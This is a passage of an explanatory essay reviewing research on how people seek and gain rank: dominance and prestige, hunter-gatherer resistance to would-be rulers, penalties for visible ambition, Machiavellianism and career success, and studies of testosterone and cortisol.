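In a second study, 59 other students wore eye trackers while they watched two minutes of clips showing three members of one group. Researchers often treat attention as a sign of rank. The students looked at a person for 1.60 seconds longer for each extra point they gave that person for dominance, and 1.94 seconds longer for each extra point for prestige, after adjusting for how much the person spoke and where they sat. But the clips showed only 12 people in all, and the researchers had asked the students to think about whom they would like to work with, which gave them a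 reason to study everyone.

People's reputations for dominance and prestige were unrelated in the moon groups, with a correlation of 0.01. Wanting dominance and wanting prestige seem to go together more often. Cui (2026), in *Social power motives, gendered traits, and aggression in eSports*, surveyed 295 players of a Chinese online battle game and found a correlation of 0.54 between the two desires. Some people may want rank itself and take whichever route is open to them.

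### How long dominance lasts

Twenty minutes is too short for a group to tire of a domineering member. In *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, Redhead, Cheng and colleagues followed groups that worked together for longer. Prestige and rank reinforced each other over time, while the link between dominance and rank weakened. In a later review, *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy*, Cheng likewise concluded that relationships based on dominance are less stable.

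In a group of equals, members gradually find out who is useful and can stop listening to someone who is merely loud. But a bully who becomes head nurse may keep her influence longer, because she can punish people with bad shifts and poor appraisals. Cheng and colleagues point out that organizations often promote people for their skill and then give them control over rewards and punishments, so prestige can give people the means to dominate others.

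Prestige doesn't always go to the people who know the most about the task. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* reports that community groups had both kinds of hierarchy, but neither was related to members' knowledge of the task. According to The Psychologist, the groups came from Cornwall and the task was a general knowledge quiz. Members may have earned their prestige in other ways, such as by singing well or making good board games, or they may have kept it after the reasons for it were gone.

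People are usually reluctant to give dominant leaders influence voluntarily, but *Rebels with a cause?* cites studies in which they became more willing during economic uncertainty or competition with another group. They may want an intimidating leader if they expect him to intimidate mostly the other side. This resembles Hobbes's argument that insecurity makes people seek power, except that here they give it to someone else.

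### When the followers combine

A bully who can frighten people one at a time may be helpless if they act together. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1999) used this point to explain equality among nomadic hunter-gatherers. He argued that humans, like chimpanzees, have inherited a tendency to form hierarchies, but that these bands have no rulers because the other members unite against anyone who tries to become one. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the weak jointly dominate the strong.

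Ridicule is one of the milder ways groups resist people who seek rank. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, a hunter who has killed a large animal is supposed to say that he saw nothing, or "maybe just a tiny one". The men who help him carry it home complain about having come so far for a pile of bones. One !Kung healer explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief, so they insult his meat to "cool his heart and make him gentle".

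If ridicule fails, a band may ignore a man's orders, shun him, expel him or kill him. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, which contains extracts from Boehm's 1993 article, describes several killings. A !Kung community may execute extremely aggressive men, for example, and the Yaruro of South America killed a "chief" who had made his own deals with outsiders.

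Boehm's most detailed case of disobedience is milder. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with a band of about thirty Utku, nomadic Inuit in northern Canada. Her adoptive father, Inuttiaq, was more forceful than most Utku and led the band's Christian services. At one point he began telling the congregation when to stand up. People obeyed at first, but gradually most of them came to ignore him. He stopped giving the orders and kept the band's respect. Boehm thinks the others cared little about standing up in church but worried about what Inuttiaq might order next.

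Briggs herself fared worse. After she angrily told some visiting sportsmen that the Utku depended on the canoe they wanted to borrow, the band shunned her for about three months. Briggs thought her displays of anger had frightened people, while Boehm adds that she had tried to make a decision for the whole group. The Utku disliked both anger and bossiness, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the shunning.

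### Did people choose to be equal?

The main rival explanation is that hunter-gatherers are equal because of how they live, and would be even if no one tried to enforce equality. People who move camp several times a year can't accumulate much property, and when food is scattered and unpredictable, no one can easily control the supply. Groups also change members often, which makes it hard for anyone to build authority.

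Boehm replied that some farmers and herders are just as egalitarian, although they live differently. This is a fair argument against crediting equality to any single way of life, but it doesn't show that deliberate resistance is the cause everywhere. The explanations can work together, since it is easier to defy a man who owns no more than you do and whose camp you can leave.

A more serious problem is that there is little direct evidence. Boehm admitted that several hundred accounts of hunter-gatherers contain only a few detailed descriptions of a band confronting a would-be ruler. He suggested that anthropologists seldom stay long enough to see one, and that ambitious men usually back down before anyone has to punish them. Both suggestions are plausible, but if we count punishment as evidence that a band resists domination, and the absence of punishment as evidence that the threat of it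 works, almost any peaceful band will seem to confirm the theory.

Even the killings can be hard to interpret. The Gebusi of New Guinea killed people as sorcerers, and the victims may have been unusually aggressive. The anthropologist Bruce Knauft doubted that the Gebusi consciously chose them for their aggression, so Boehm left the case out of his count. Boehm later wrote that most scholars had come to accept his theory after some initial resistance, though he was not a neutral judge of its reception.

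The equality he described also applied mainly to adult men. Inuttiaq could give orders to his wife and younger male relatives without objection. Wrangham (2021) argues that alliances of men held the power of life and death over everyone in early human groups and used it to advance their own interests. If so, the men who stopped one person from ruling had a good deal of power themselves.

### The penalty for wanting status

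Some societies refuse to appoint anyone who seems too eager to lead. In *Be careful what you wish for*, Choi and Anderson (2024) give the Navajo and the Zuni as examples and test whether modern Americans similarly withhold status from people who seem too eager for it.

The research began with two surveys in which about 500 employed people each rated three of their co-workers. They gave slightly less respect to those who seemed to want status more, and thought them more selfish. The links with respect were weak, with standardized effects of −0.12 and −0.14, on a scale similar to a correlation's. The causation could also run the other way, because people may decide that a colleague they dislike wants status.

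In one experiment, 606 people all read about Kevin or Katherine, a pleasant and hard-working colleague who makes sacrifices for the organization. One version said that a desire for status drove this behaviour, another that a desire for achievement did, and a third gave no motive. Participants rated how much status they would grant this colleague on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.79 for the status-seeker, 5.91 for the achievement-seeker and 5.87 for the colleague with no stated motive.

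However, the behaviour wasn't quite constant, because the status-seeker was much more likely to work late for the team if others would notice. A colleague who works less when no one is looking deserves less respect whatever his motives, so this difference may account for some of the penalty.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. Participants imagined starting a new job and saw a personality report on Kevin, another new employee. In the report, his desire for status was higher than that of either 96% or only 4% of the population. Half the participants also learned that he was very team-oriented.

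| What participants knew about Kevin | Strong desire for status | Weak desire for status | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only his desire for status | 4.09 | 5.20 | 1.11 |
| Also that he was very team-oriented | 5.00 | 5.42 | 0.42 |

Most of the penalty disappeared when participants had evidence that Kevin cared about the team. They seem to have treated a wish for status mainly as a sign of selfishness. But good intentions don't remove the penalty entirely. In a further experiment, participants rated a new employee with no stated motive 5.37, one who wanted status to help his team and the company 4.68, and one who wanted it for his own career 4.03.

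These were snap judgements about an imaginary man. Real colleagues have years of other information about each other, which may be why the workplace links were so much weaker. The results on gender are mixed. In the larger workplace survey, the penalty was greater for women (−0.25) than for men (−0.09), but Katherine fared no worse than Kevin.

The experiments are about status, so they apply most directly to prestige, which depends on voluntary respect. Someone who rises through fear may not care whether people admire her. Choi and Anderson leave open whether people would react the same way to a colleague who seemed to want dominance.

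### Hidden ambition

In other studies, people who reported a stronger desire for status tended to have more of it. Choi and Anderson suggest that colleagues are bad at spotting ambition. They cite a 2015 study in which Hee Young Kim and Nathan Pettit found that people look down on the desire for status and try to hide their own. Groups may therefore punish people who seem ambitious but overlook many who hide their ambition. Choi and Anderson haven't tested this explanation. If it is right, people admit to an ambition in questionnaires that they conceal at work.

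If people lose respect when they show ambition, some will not seek a post they want. For the staff nurse in the earlier example, applying was worth 3 and the cost, C, was 2. If her colleagues would think less of her for applying, and this raises C by 1.5 to 3.5, she doesn't apply, although she wants the job as much as before. She would probably accept the job if the managers offered it, because she wouldn't have to ask for it.

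A hospital's records look the same for a nurse who wants a post but doesn't apply as for a colleague who has no interest in it. Nor can anyone use them to identify a nurse who applied years ago, found that her friends had turned cool, and decided never to try again. Asking nurses about their ambitions in front of their colleagues would be no better. When a !Kung hunter says he saw nothing, his neighbours know the custom and can tell that he has killed something big, but a visitor with a questionnaire might record him as a man without ambition.

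Researchers can get around some of people's reluctance to admit ambition by asking them anonymously, in settings where ambition is normal. The players in Cui's survey rated their own wish for dominance at 5.07 out of 7 on average, which is high for a motive that people supposedly hide. But a battle game attracts competitive people, and the players may have been thinking only of how they like to play.

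Private choices are a better test. In Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment, participants could not lose anyone's respect by wanting to decide, yet more than half still wouldn't pay to do it. Some may have learned modesty so well that they practise it even in private, which is what the !Kung healer hoped to achieve by insulting the meat.

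## Does manipulation help people gain power?

If groups unite against bullies and withhold respect from people who look ambitious, someone who wants power may do best to hide both the ambition and the methods. For example, a nurse might try to become head nurse by praising every idea the hospital's managers have, taking credit for a colleague's new handover sheet, and mentioning with apparent regret that the other likely candidate has been making mistakes. This is manipulation rather than dominance, because she frightens nobody, and she has no special skill that would earn her prestige. It works only as long as the managers don't notice it.

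Psychologists use the term Machiavellianism for a cynical view of people combined with a willingness to manipulate them for gain. People with this trait often win laboratory games. Research on careers is harder to interpret, because German surveys link manipulation to management posts, while an American study that followed students for about 14 years found that selfish and combative people had no advantage.

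### Turning Machiavelli into a questionnaire

Niccolò Machiavelli's *The Prince* advised rulers on how to take and keep power, by deceit if necessary. The American psychologists Richard Christie and Florence Geis wanted to know whether people who agree with this advice behave differently. In *Studies in Machiavellianism* (1970), they describe rewriting passages from Machiavelli as statements for modern readers and adding some of their own. One statement is that people should hide their real reasons for doing something unless it is useful to reveal them. Others concern human nature, such as whether most people are basically good and kind.

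Christie and Geis started with 71 statements and kept the 20 that best separated people with high and low totals. People rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and researchers add 20 to the total, so scores run from 40 to 160. Half of the statements contradict Machiavelli, so researchers reverse the ratings for those. Someone who strongly agrees with all 20 gets (10 × 7) + (10 × 1) + 20 = 100, the middle of the scale, so agreeing with everything doesn't make a person look Machiavellian.

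A skilled manipulator may lie on the questionnaire. Christie and Geis wrote another version in which people choose between statements that sound about equally respectable, which makes it harder to give a flattering answer.

### When high scorers win

In their best-known experiment, Christie and Geis put ten one-dollar bills on a table in front of three people who had scored differently on the scale, one high, one medium and one low. Any two could take the money if they agreed how to split it, and the third would get nothing. A player could abandon one partner for a better offer from the other until two of them settled on a deal.

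If the scale had nothing to do with bargaining, each type of player would have averaged about $3.33. Across seven groups, the high scorers averaged $5.57, the medium scorers $3.14 and the low scorers $1.29. Seven groups is a very small sample, but the gap is large.

High scorers' advantage varied with the conditions of the game. In another game, players formed alliances using cards of unequal strength, and high scorers had a greater advantage when the cards were hidden than when everyone could see them. In a third, players acted as legislators and traded votes. High scorers did better than others when the bills concerned issues that stirred strong feelings, but not when the bills were trivial.

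Christie and Geis concluded that high scorers win when people deal face to face, when the rules leave room to improvise, and when emotions distract the other players. They suggested that high scorers stay cool and focus on winning while others get caught up in the argument or in the people they are arguing with. A job interview meets all three conditions fairly well, unlike a written examination, which meets none. But these findings came from games among students who had no reason to deal with one another again, whereas a nurse who cheats a colleague may need her help later.

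### The Dark Triad

Machiavellianism overlaps with two other unpleasant traits. Narcissism involves a sense of superiority and a craving for admiration, and psychopathy involves callousness, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams named the three traits the Dark Triad in 2002, after noticing that all three involve coldness, duplicity, aggression and self-promotion (Furnham and Treglown, 2021, *The Dark Side of High-Fliers*). The labels cover ordinary differences between people and don't imply a psychiatric diagnosis.

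Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism should affect a career differently. A narcissist may overestimate his abilities, and someone high in psychopathy may insult a superior on impulse. Someone high in Machiavellianism is more likely to wait until she can break a rule without anyone noticing.

Spurk, Keller and Hirschi (2016), in *Do bad guys get ahead or fall behind?*, compared the three traits among 793 early-career employees in German private industry. They controlled for gender, age, education, working hours, time in the job and firm size. Employees who scored higher on Machiavellianism were more likely to hold a leadership position and were more satisfied with their careers, while those who scored higher on narcissism earned more. Those who scored higher on psychopathy did worse on all three measures.

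Because this survey measured people only once, it can't show whether the trait or the position came first. *Aspects of psychopathic personality relate to lower subjective and objective professional success* (Eisenbarth, 2021) adds some evidence about timing. More coldhearted employees had less objective success, and this was still true a year later. Employees with more "fearless dominance", a bolder side of psychopathy, tended to feel more successful.

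People high in these traits may also overestimate their own success. In *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, Mahadevan and Jordan (2025) questioned 591 people and found that those with stronger Dark Triad traits generally wanted status more and thought they had more of it, but neither result shows that other people respected them.

### Managers in a German panel

The largest body of evidence comes from a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly. *Are Managers More Machiavellian than Other Employees?* (Baktash and Jirjahn, 2023) uses 8,587 sets of answers from 4,631 German employees, collected in 2016, 2018 and 2020. The survey measured Machiavellianism with three statements about manipulating others, using deceit or lies, and using flattery to get one's way. Employees rated how well each described them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (perfectly).

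Managers averaged 1.96 on the manipulation scale, and other employees averaged 1.71. The typical manager said that these descriptions barely fitted, but still reported slightly more manipulation than other employees did. Among employees with similar backgrounds and similar levels of the other dark traits, an extra point on the scale raised the chance of being a manager by 1.3 percentage points. This is a relative increase of 31%, because only 4.2% of the answers came from managers. Most highly manipulative employees were still not managers.

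| Trait | Spurk and colleagues | Baktash and Jirjahn |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | More likely to hold a leadership position; more satisfied | More likely to be a manager |
| Narcissism | Higher salary | Less likely to be a manager if they resented rivals; no reliable link for seeking admiration |
| Psychopathy | Lower salary and satisfaction; less likely to hold a leadership position | No reliable link with being a manager |

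Baktash and Jirjahn also wondered whether being too manipulative could backfire, because colleagues would eventually catch on. They found no sign of this. The most manipulative quarter of employees were the most likely to be managers, and the least manipulative quarter were the least likely.

Their explanation is that employers can't observe everything their staff do. Several employees may compete for one promotion, so damaging a rival's reputation helps as much as improving one's own. Bosses also rely on personal judgement when they appraise people, and may favour those who agree with them. A manipulative nurse could focus on projects the hospital's managers will notice, or exchange favours with a superior who assigns the best work. Some firms may even want a manager who is willing to mislead staff or investors. This is plausible, but the survey can't show which of these methods, if any,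 the managers used.

### Does the trait come before the job?

Managing people may itself teach someone to flatter and deceive. To test for this, Baktash and Jirjahn took employees who were not yet managers and compared their Machiavellianism scores with their jobs two years later. An extra point on the score raised the chance of becoming a manager by half a percentage point, from a base of about 1%. This is better evidence than a comparison of people who already have different jobs, though it depends on only about 40 new managers.

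The study found no reliable evidence that being a manager made people more manipulative over the next two years. But the margin of error includes an increase of up to about 0.13 points, roughly half the gap between managers and other employees, so some of the gap could still come from the job.

Something else, such as a competitive upbringing, might also make people both manipulative and successful. Economists address this problem by looking for an "instrumental variable", something that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Baktash and Jirjahn used the death of a partner, child, parent or sibling. They reasoned that bereavement reminds people of their moral values and makes them less manipulative, but has no direct effect on whether they are managers.

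Bereaved employees scored 0.075 points lower on Machiavellianism. The analysis then implied that an extra point raises the chance of being a manager by about 27 percentage points. This estimate is about 20 times the ordinary one, and its margin of error runs from about −5 to 58 percentage points.

This figure is fragile. A bereaved employee's chance of being a manager was apparently lower by 0.075 × 27, or about 2 percentage points. Bereavement affected only 1.9% of the answers, about 163, so the estimate depends on there being roughly three fewer managers among them than expected. Grieving people may also give up a demanding job for reasons unrelated to their views on lying. Baktash and Jirjahn advise treating this kind of analysis as exploratory, and it adds little to the simpler comparison over time.

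### Women, men and the top jobs

*Up to the Top or Stuck in the Middle* (Baktash and Jirjahn, 2026) examines whether manipulation helps women as much as men. Among university graduates in the same survey, an extra point of Machiavellianism raised the chance of being a manager by 3.7 percentage points for men and 2.0 for women. It made both sexes more likely to reach middle management. But among middle and top managers, it raised only men's chance of being at the top, by 9.2 percentage points.

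Senior women may attract more scrutiny, have less access to informal networks and face a harsher reaction if people catch them manipulating others. In psychological research, Machiavellian men had better impulse control than other men, while Machiavellian women had worse impulse control than other women.

The result for middle managers is fairly reliable, but the result for top managers is not. The data include only 36 sets of answers from top managers, 22 from women and 14 from men, and some may come from the same person in different years. The analysis for men used 15 characteristics to distinguish those 14 sets from 120 sets by middle managers. With so few cases, one or two unusual top managers could produce a striking result.

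### Disagreeable students, 14 years later

In *People with disagreeable personalities ... do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) tested the common belief that nice people finish last. They gave personality questionnaires to undergraduates and business students at American universities before the students' careers had begun, then contacted them again in 2018, on average about 14 years later.

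In the first of two studies, 457 former students reported how much influence they had over decisions, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they ranked in their organizations. Disagreeableness, which covers selfish, quarrelsome, cold and deceitful behaviour, was almost unrelated to a measure of power that combined these answers (standardized effect 0.045, margin of error −0.04 to 0.14). The effect for extraversion was 0.25, so the method could detect a link between personality and power.

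The second study, of 214 other former students, also used ratings by 540 of their co-workers. The effect of disagreeableness on power was 0.02, and extraversion again predicted power. Co-workers' ratings of power agreed fairly well with participants' own, so the null result doesn't come from disagreeable people underestimating their own power.

The co-workers also rated how participants behaved, which suggests why disagreeableness made no difference:

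| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with earlier disagreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Caring for and helping others | 0.36 | −0.23 |
| Building alliances with influential people and similar "political" behaviour | 0.49 | −0.09 |
| Doing the job well | 0.45 | −0.11 |

Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with a score about 0.11 higher on the standardized measure of power. They were also less helpful, which was associated with a score about 0.16 lower. The two effects roughly cancelled out. However, the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time, so people may have begun to intimidate others only after they gained power.

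Gender, ethnicity, age, and the size and culture of the organization made no difference to the result. Even in organizations that participants described as harsh and selfish, disagreeable people had no advantage. But they had no disadvantage either, so employers were not keeping them out of powerful jobs.

### How both findings can be true

Manipulativeness and disagreeableness are different traits. The nurse who flatters the managers may be charming to nearly everyone, while a colleague who snaps at people and refuses to swap shifts may be honest. In Baktash and Jirjahn's data, the correlation between Machiavellianism and agreeableness was only −0.27. Managers were also about as agreeable as other employees (averaging 3.27 and 3.30), which is close to Anderson and colleagues' result, even though the managers were more manipulative.

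The German link is also so weak that the American study could have missed it. The gap in Machiavellianism between managers and others is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.07, or about 0.15 after a standard correction for how few employees were managers. If manipulation is the only part of disagreeableness that helps people rise, disagreeableness should correlate with power at about 0.04 (0.15 × 0.27). Anderson and colleagues' estimates of 0.045 and 0.02 are compatible with that.

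They did examine narrower parts of disagreeableness separately, and none predicted power. This is some evidence against the idea that deceit helps, but with a few hundred people they could easily have missed an effect of the size found in Germany.

In Anderson and colleagues' table of behaviours, political behaviour had the strongest link with power and almost no link with disagreeableness. They don't use "political" to mean dishonest, but it includes building alliances with influential people, which is also a typical tactic of Machiavellian employees. Disagreeable people seem to suffer socially for their selfishness without being any better at politics.

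The two teams also measured different kinds of success. The German surveys recorded whether someone had a manager's job, which may depend on a few superiors who see little of the candidate's daily behaviour. The American team put more weight on influence, which depends on colleagues who deal with the person all the time. A manipulative nurse may need to deceive the hospital's managers only until they appoint her. If the other nurses then learn not to trust her, she could keep the title but have little influence beyond setting the rota.

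This also fits the bargaining games, which ended before the losers could retaliate. If the main danger is a bad reputation, manipulators should benefit from changing jobs often. Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable people who changed employers more often did no better than those who stayed, but no one seems to have made the same comparison for Machiavellianism.

### Wanting power and winning it

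Christie and Geis's scale covers both cynicism and manipulation, which may have opposite effects on a career. *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it* (Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Ren, 2023) studied cynicism alone. Among 688 students in the Netherlands, those who were more cynical had a stronger desire for power, with a correlation of 0.24. They were also more willing to exploit people, but cynicism was even more closely linked to the fear of being exploited. Like Hobbes's modest man, cynical people seem to want power partly for safety.

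Cynics were less successful at getting power. In virtual teams, members were less likely to see them as leaders. In a study that followed about 9,000 German employees for up to 10 years, the more cynical were less likely to reach a leadership position. In the rule p(B + I − H) > C, cynicism seems to raise B, because power offers protection, and to lower p, the chance of success. Cynics may therefore try for power more often than others but get it less often.

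The three statements in the German panel don't mention human nature, so they measure manipulation without cynicism. That may help explain why people in the panel who scored higher on Machiavellianism were more likely to hold management posts, while among other German employees the more cynical were less likely to. Christie and Geis's full scale combines manipulation and cynicism, so the result of a study that used it would depend on which association was stronger. The people who gain most from manipulation may be those who don't expect the worst of everyone, since constant suspicion makes it hard to build alliances.

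### Once they have the job

Manipulative people do not seem to be better at their work, which is evidence against the idea that they gain power through better performance. Furnham and Treglown describe a meta-analysis by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues of more than 40,000 people. Employees high in Machiavellianism or psychopathy did their jobs slightly worse than others, and narcissism had no reliable link with performance. All three traits were linked to more harmful behaviour at work, such as theft or sabotage. According to Furnham and Treglown, the harm was greater when people with these traits had more authority, and smaller in organizations with a strong sense of collective commitment.

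The link with performance was very small, so the typical manipulative employee is hardly incompetent. But together with the German findings, it suggests that such people don't win promotion through better work. However, the two sets of findings come from different groups of people, and good flatterers may get better performance ratings than they deserve.

Politicians in office are harder to study because few will complete a personality test. Ronald Deluga (2001), in *American Presidential Machiavellianism*, removed the names from profiles of 39 presidents and asked raters to complete Christie and Geis's questionnaire for each. The presidents who seemed more Machiavellian also had higher ratings for charisma and performance. But the profiles came from biographical accounts, and a biographer who knows that a president got his way may describe as cunning the same tricks he would call dishonest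 in a president who failed.

In *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* (2016), Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues coded the gestures, expressions and voices of 151 senators in recorded speeches. They measured influence by how many colleagues cosponsored a senator's bills. Senators whose behaviour suggested virtues such as courage and wisdom became more influential after taking on leadership roles. Those whose behaviour suggested Dark Triad traits, especially psychopathy, gained no influence or lost some.

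Judging someone's character from the way he gives a speech is risky, because a talented manipulator might well have passed for a wise and courageous senator. Still, the result fits the idea that manipulation works best on people who don't know the manipulator well. A senator needs the same colleagues' votes year after year, so they have plenty of time to find out whether he keeps his promises.

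## What do hormones and the brain contribute to dominance?

Researchers have studied whether testosterone helps explain why some people enjoy competing for rank and others find it exhausting. Testosterone is the main male sex hormone, though women also produce it in smaller amounts. Many small studies linked it to dominance, competition and risk-taking. But when researchers compared hundreds of men given testosterone with men given a placebo, they found no measurable difference in how the two groups competed, bargained or gambled.

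### Testosterone before and after a contest

In many bird species, a male's testosterone rises when a rival challenges him, which promotes aggression. The "challenge hypothesis" extends this idea to people. *Leader emergence and affective empathy* describes a related theory, Allan Mazur's biosocial model, in which gaining status raises testosterone and losing status lowers it. These changes then make people more or less inclined to seek further status. If a nurse beats a colleague to the post of head nurse, her testosterone should rise and make her keener to try for the next post. Her colleague's should fall and make him less likely to apply again.

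The evidence is better for the first half of this cycle than for the second. *Testosterone, Cortisol, and Status-Striving Personality Features* (Grebe, Del Giudice and colleagues, 2019) cites a meta-analysis in which testosterone rose more in winners than in losers. Other meta-analyses found modest links between testosterone and both aggression and risk-taking, but one found no link with leadership.

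Studies that only measure testosterone can't show whether it makes people seek status. If head nurses had more testosterone than staff nurses, the hormone might have led them to apply for the job, or the promotion might have raised their levels, as Mazur's model predicts. Age and time of day also affect testosterone, so a study that tested the head nurses in the morning and the staff nurses after lunch could find a difference unrelated to rank.

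### Does cortisol block the effect?

The correlations between testosterone and dominance are inconsistent. In 2010 Pranjal Mehta and Robert Josephs suggested that this was because researchers were ignoring cortisol, a hormone that the adrenal glands release under stress. According to their "dual-hormone hypothesis", testosterone promotes dominance only when cortisol is low. Cortisol can suppress testosterone production and weaken testosterone's effect on the body. People with high cortisol also tend to be more anxious and to avoid social risks, so they may want status but hold back from competing for it.

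Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. Suppose that

dominance = 0.1 × T − 0.1 × T × C

T is testosterone and C is cortisol, and all three quantities are in standard deviations above or below the average. For someone with high testosterone (T = 1) and low cortisol (C = −1), the formula gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The other combinations work the same way:

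| | Low testosterone (−1) | High testosterone (+1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cortisol (−1) | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| High cortisol (+1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this invented case, testosterone affects dominance only among relaxed people. A study that didn't account for cortisol would mix relaxed and stressed people and find only a weak link, and a study of unusually stressed people might find none.

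The real interaction seems to be much smaller. *A meta-analytical evaluation of the dual-hormone hypothesis* (Dekkers, Agelink and colleagues, 2019) combined 33 studies with 8,538 people, covering outcomes that included status, dominance, aggression, risk-taking and psychopathy. The average interaction was in the predicted direction but was only −0.061 on the same scale as a correlation, so it accounts for about 0.4% of the differences between people. Even this figure may be too high, because Dekkers and colleagues also found signs that researchers had published favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones.

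Grebe and colleagues were more critical. They examined how far the published positive results cleared the usual threshold for statistical significance. If an effect is real and the studies are large enough to detect it, many results should clear the threshold easily, but few of these did. They estimated that the typical study had only a 16% chance of detecting the effect, with a margin of error from 5% to 44%. With such low odds, most studies would miss a real effect, and the few that found it would tend to exaggerate its size.

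They also complained that the hypothesis is too easy to confirm. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. One study found that people with high testosterone and falling cortisol were more likely to reject unfair offers, while another found that people whose testosterone rose as their cortisol fell were more likely to accept them. Researchers have counted both results as support, because refusing an insulting offer and taking the money can both be seen as ways to get ahead.

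Grebe and colleagues then tested the interaction in seven samples, totaling 718 people, that they had collected for other purposes. It averaged 0.02, a slight effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Testosterone correlated with the main measures of status-striving at about 0.07 in men and 0.09 in women, too weak to distinguish from chance. Most of these measures were self-reports, however, and hormones might affect what people do without changing how they see themselves.

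Shields, Brandes and colleagues (2021) addressed that objection in *Do Testosterone and Cortisol Jointly Relate to Adolescent Dominance?* by measuring dominance in several ways in 337 adolescents. They preregistered the study, publishing their predictions and planned analyses in advance. They measured both hormones in hair and saliva, had observers rate the teenagers in a leadership task, and gave the teenagers and their caregivers questionnaires about dominance. The observers' ratings showed a small interaction between the hormones in the predicted direction, but for the questionnaires the interaction was close to zero or in the opposite direction. Observers even rated teenagers with more testosterone in their saliva as slightly less dominant.

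### Giving men testosterone

Researchers can separate cause from effect by randomly giving some people testosterone and others a placebo. Knight, Morales and colleagues did this with 115 men in *The Causal Effect of Testosterone on Men's Competitive Behavior*. The men rubbed on a gel containing either testosterone or a placebo, then played an arithmetic game three hours later. In each round, a man had ten seconds to check as many simple sums as he could. He could choose to earn $2 a point regardless of anyone else's score, or to compete against someone who had played earlier, earning $4 a point if he won and nothing if he lost.

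Men who had received testosterone chose to compete in 67.5% of these rounds, compared with 59.1% for the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the men learned whether they had beaten each opponent in a compulsory round, they could choose to compete again, and the rates were 48.6% and 47.7% respectively. Testosterone also had no greater effect on men with low cortisol, contrary to the original dual-hormone hypothesis.

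Knight and colleagues did find a more complicated pattern that depended on the opponent. At first the men saw only photographs. Those with high cortisol who had received testosterone were much keener to compete against women than against men, while those with low cortisol hardly distinguished between them. The men rated the women as worse at arithmetic, so Knight and colleagues think the men saw them as easy opponents. Once the men knew the results of earlier rounds, their preferences depended on who had won instead of on gender. Among men given testosterone, those with high cortisol preferred opponents they had already beaten, while those with low cortisol leaned towards opponents who had beaten them.

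Knight and colleagues conclude that testosterone makes men care more about status, and that relaxed men then try to gain it while stressed men try not to lose it. This would explain why average effects are so weak. Mehta and Josephs had seen a similar pattern in 2010, so Knight and colleagues had reason to expect it. But the estimate is very imprecise. In the later rounds, the odds ratio for the three-way interaction was 9.55, with a margin of error from 1.75 to 52.20. The experiment also manipulated only testosterone, so something that accompanies high cortisol, such as anxiety, could be responsible instead.

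*The role of exogenous testosterone and social environment* (Polo, Fajardo and colleagues, 2024) tested the theory that testosterone promotes both dominance and prestige, the two routes to rank. The researchers gave 95 young Chilean men testosterone in one session and a placebo in another, so that they could compare each man with himself. Contrary to the theory, testosterone did not make the men more aggressive when aggression could bring status, or more cooperative when cooperation could.

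### The trial with 1,000 men

Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) report the largest test in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*. Between 2018 and 2023, they recruited 1,000 Canadian men aged 18 to 45 and gave half of them a testosterone gel to put in their noses. Neither the men nor the staff knew who had the real gel. Earlier research had shown that this dose raises blood testosterone by 60% to 80% within half an hour, so the men waited 30 minutes before starting a series of tasks for real money.

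The trial tested nine predictions, mostly taken from smaller studies. In the table, "trust" is how much money a man gives a partner, who receives three times that amount and can return some of it.

| Behaviour | Predicted effect of testosterone | Difference from placebo (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of $10 | Higher | $0.06 higher (−0.09 to 0.19) |
| Share of unfair offers rejected | Higher | 1.5 percentage points higher (−2.6 to 5.6) |
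| Trust, out of $10 | Lower | $0.08 higher (−0.24 to 0.39) |
| Share of the tripled money returned | Higher | 0.4 points higher (−1.5 to 2.2) |
| Gift to another participant, out of $10 | Lower | $0.04 lower (−0.30 to 0.22) |
| Choosing to compete for pay | More often | 1.9 points more often (−4.1 to 7.9) |
| Avoiding risk | Less | No reliable difference |
| Avoiding losses | Less | No reliable difference |
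| Giving less to charity when giving costs more | Less | No reliable difference |

The results supported none of the nine predictions. Dreber and colleagues calculate that their results are strong evidence against any predicted effect larger than about 0.15 to 0.26 standard deviations, depending on the task. Testosterone had no greater effect on willingness to compete in men who described themselves as dominant, or in men with low cortisol, than in other men.

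The researchers did not measure dominance directly or ask the men whether they wanted power over others. The trial's closest measure was willingness to compete, and the charity task was also partly about status. Generosity may earn more respect when it is expensive, so a man seeking status should be less put off by the cost. None of the nine main tests compared strong opponents with weak ones, so the trial did not directly test the pattern that Knight and colleagues found. Dreber and colleagues also cite smaller studies in which the same dose affected men's aggression, which matters more than bargaining for gaining rank by threat.

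*Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection?* (Knight, Nave and colleagues, 2026) found that testosterone did not make men more confident, which is one way it might have made them bolder. The 1,000 men, apparently the same ones, answered seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers and guessed how many they had got right. Those who had received testosterone did about as well as the others, but their guesses averaged about a third of a question lower. *Contrary to popular belief, a testosterone boost doesn't make men overconfident* (Dolan, 2026) reports that both groups also thought they had done better than the average participant, and that testosterone made no difference to how much better. Gideon Nave, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the drop in confidence was unexpected and needs replication.

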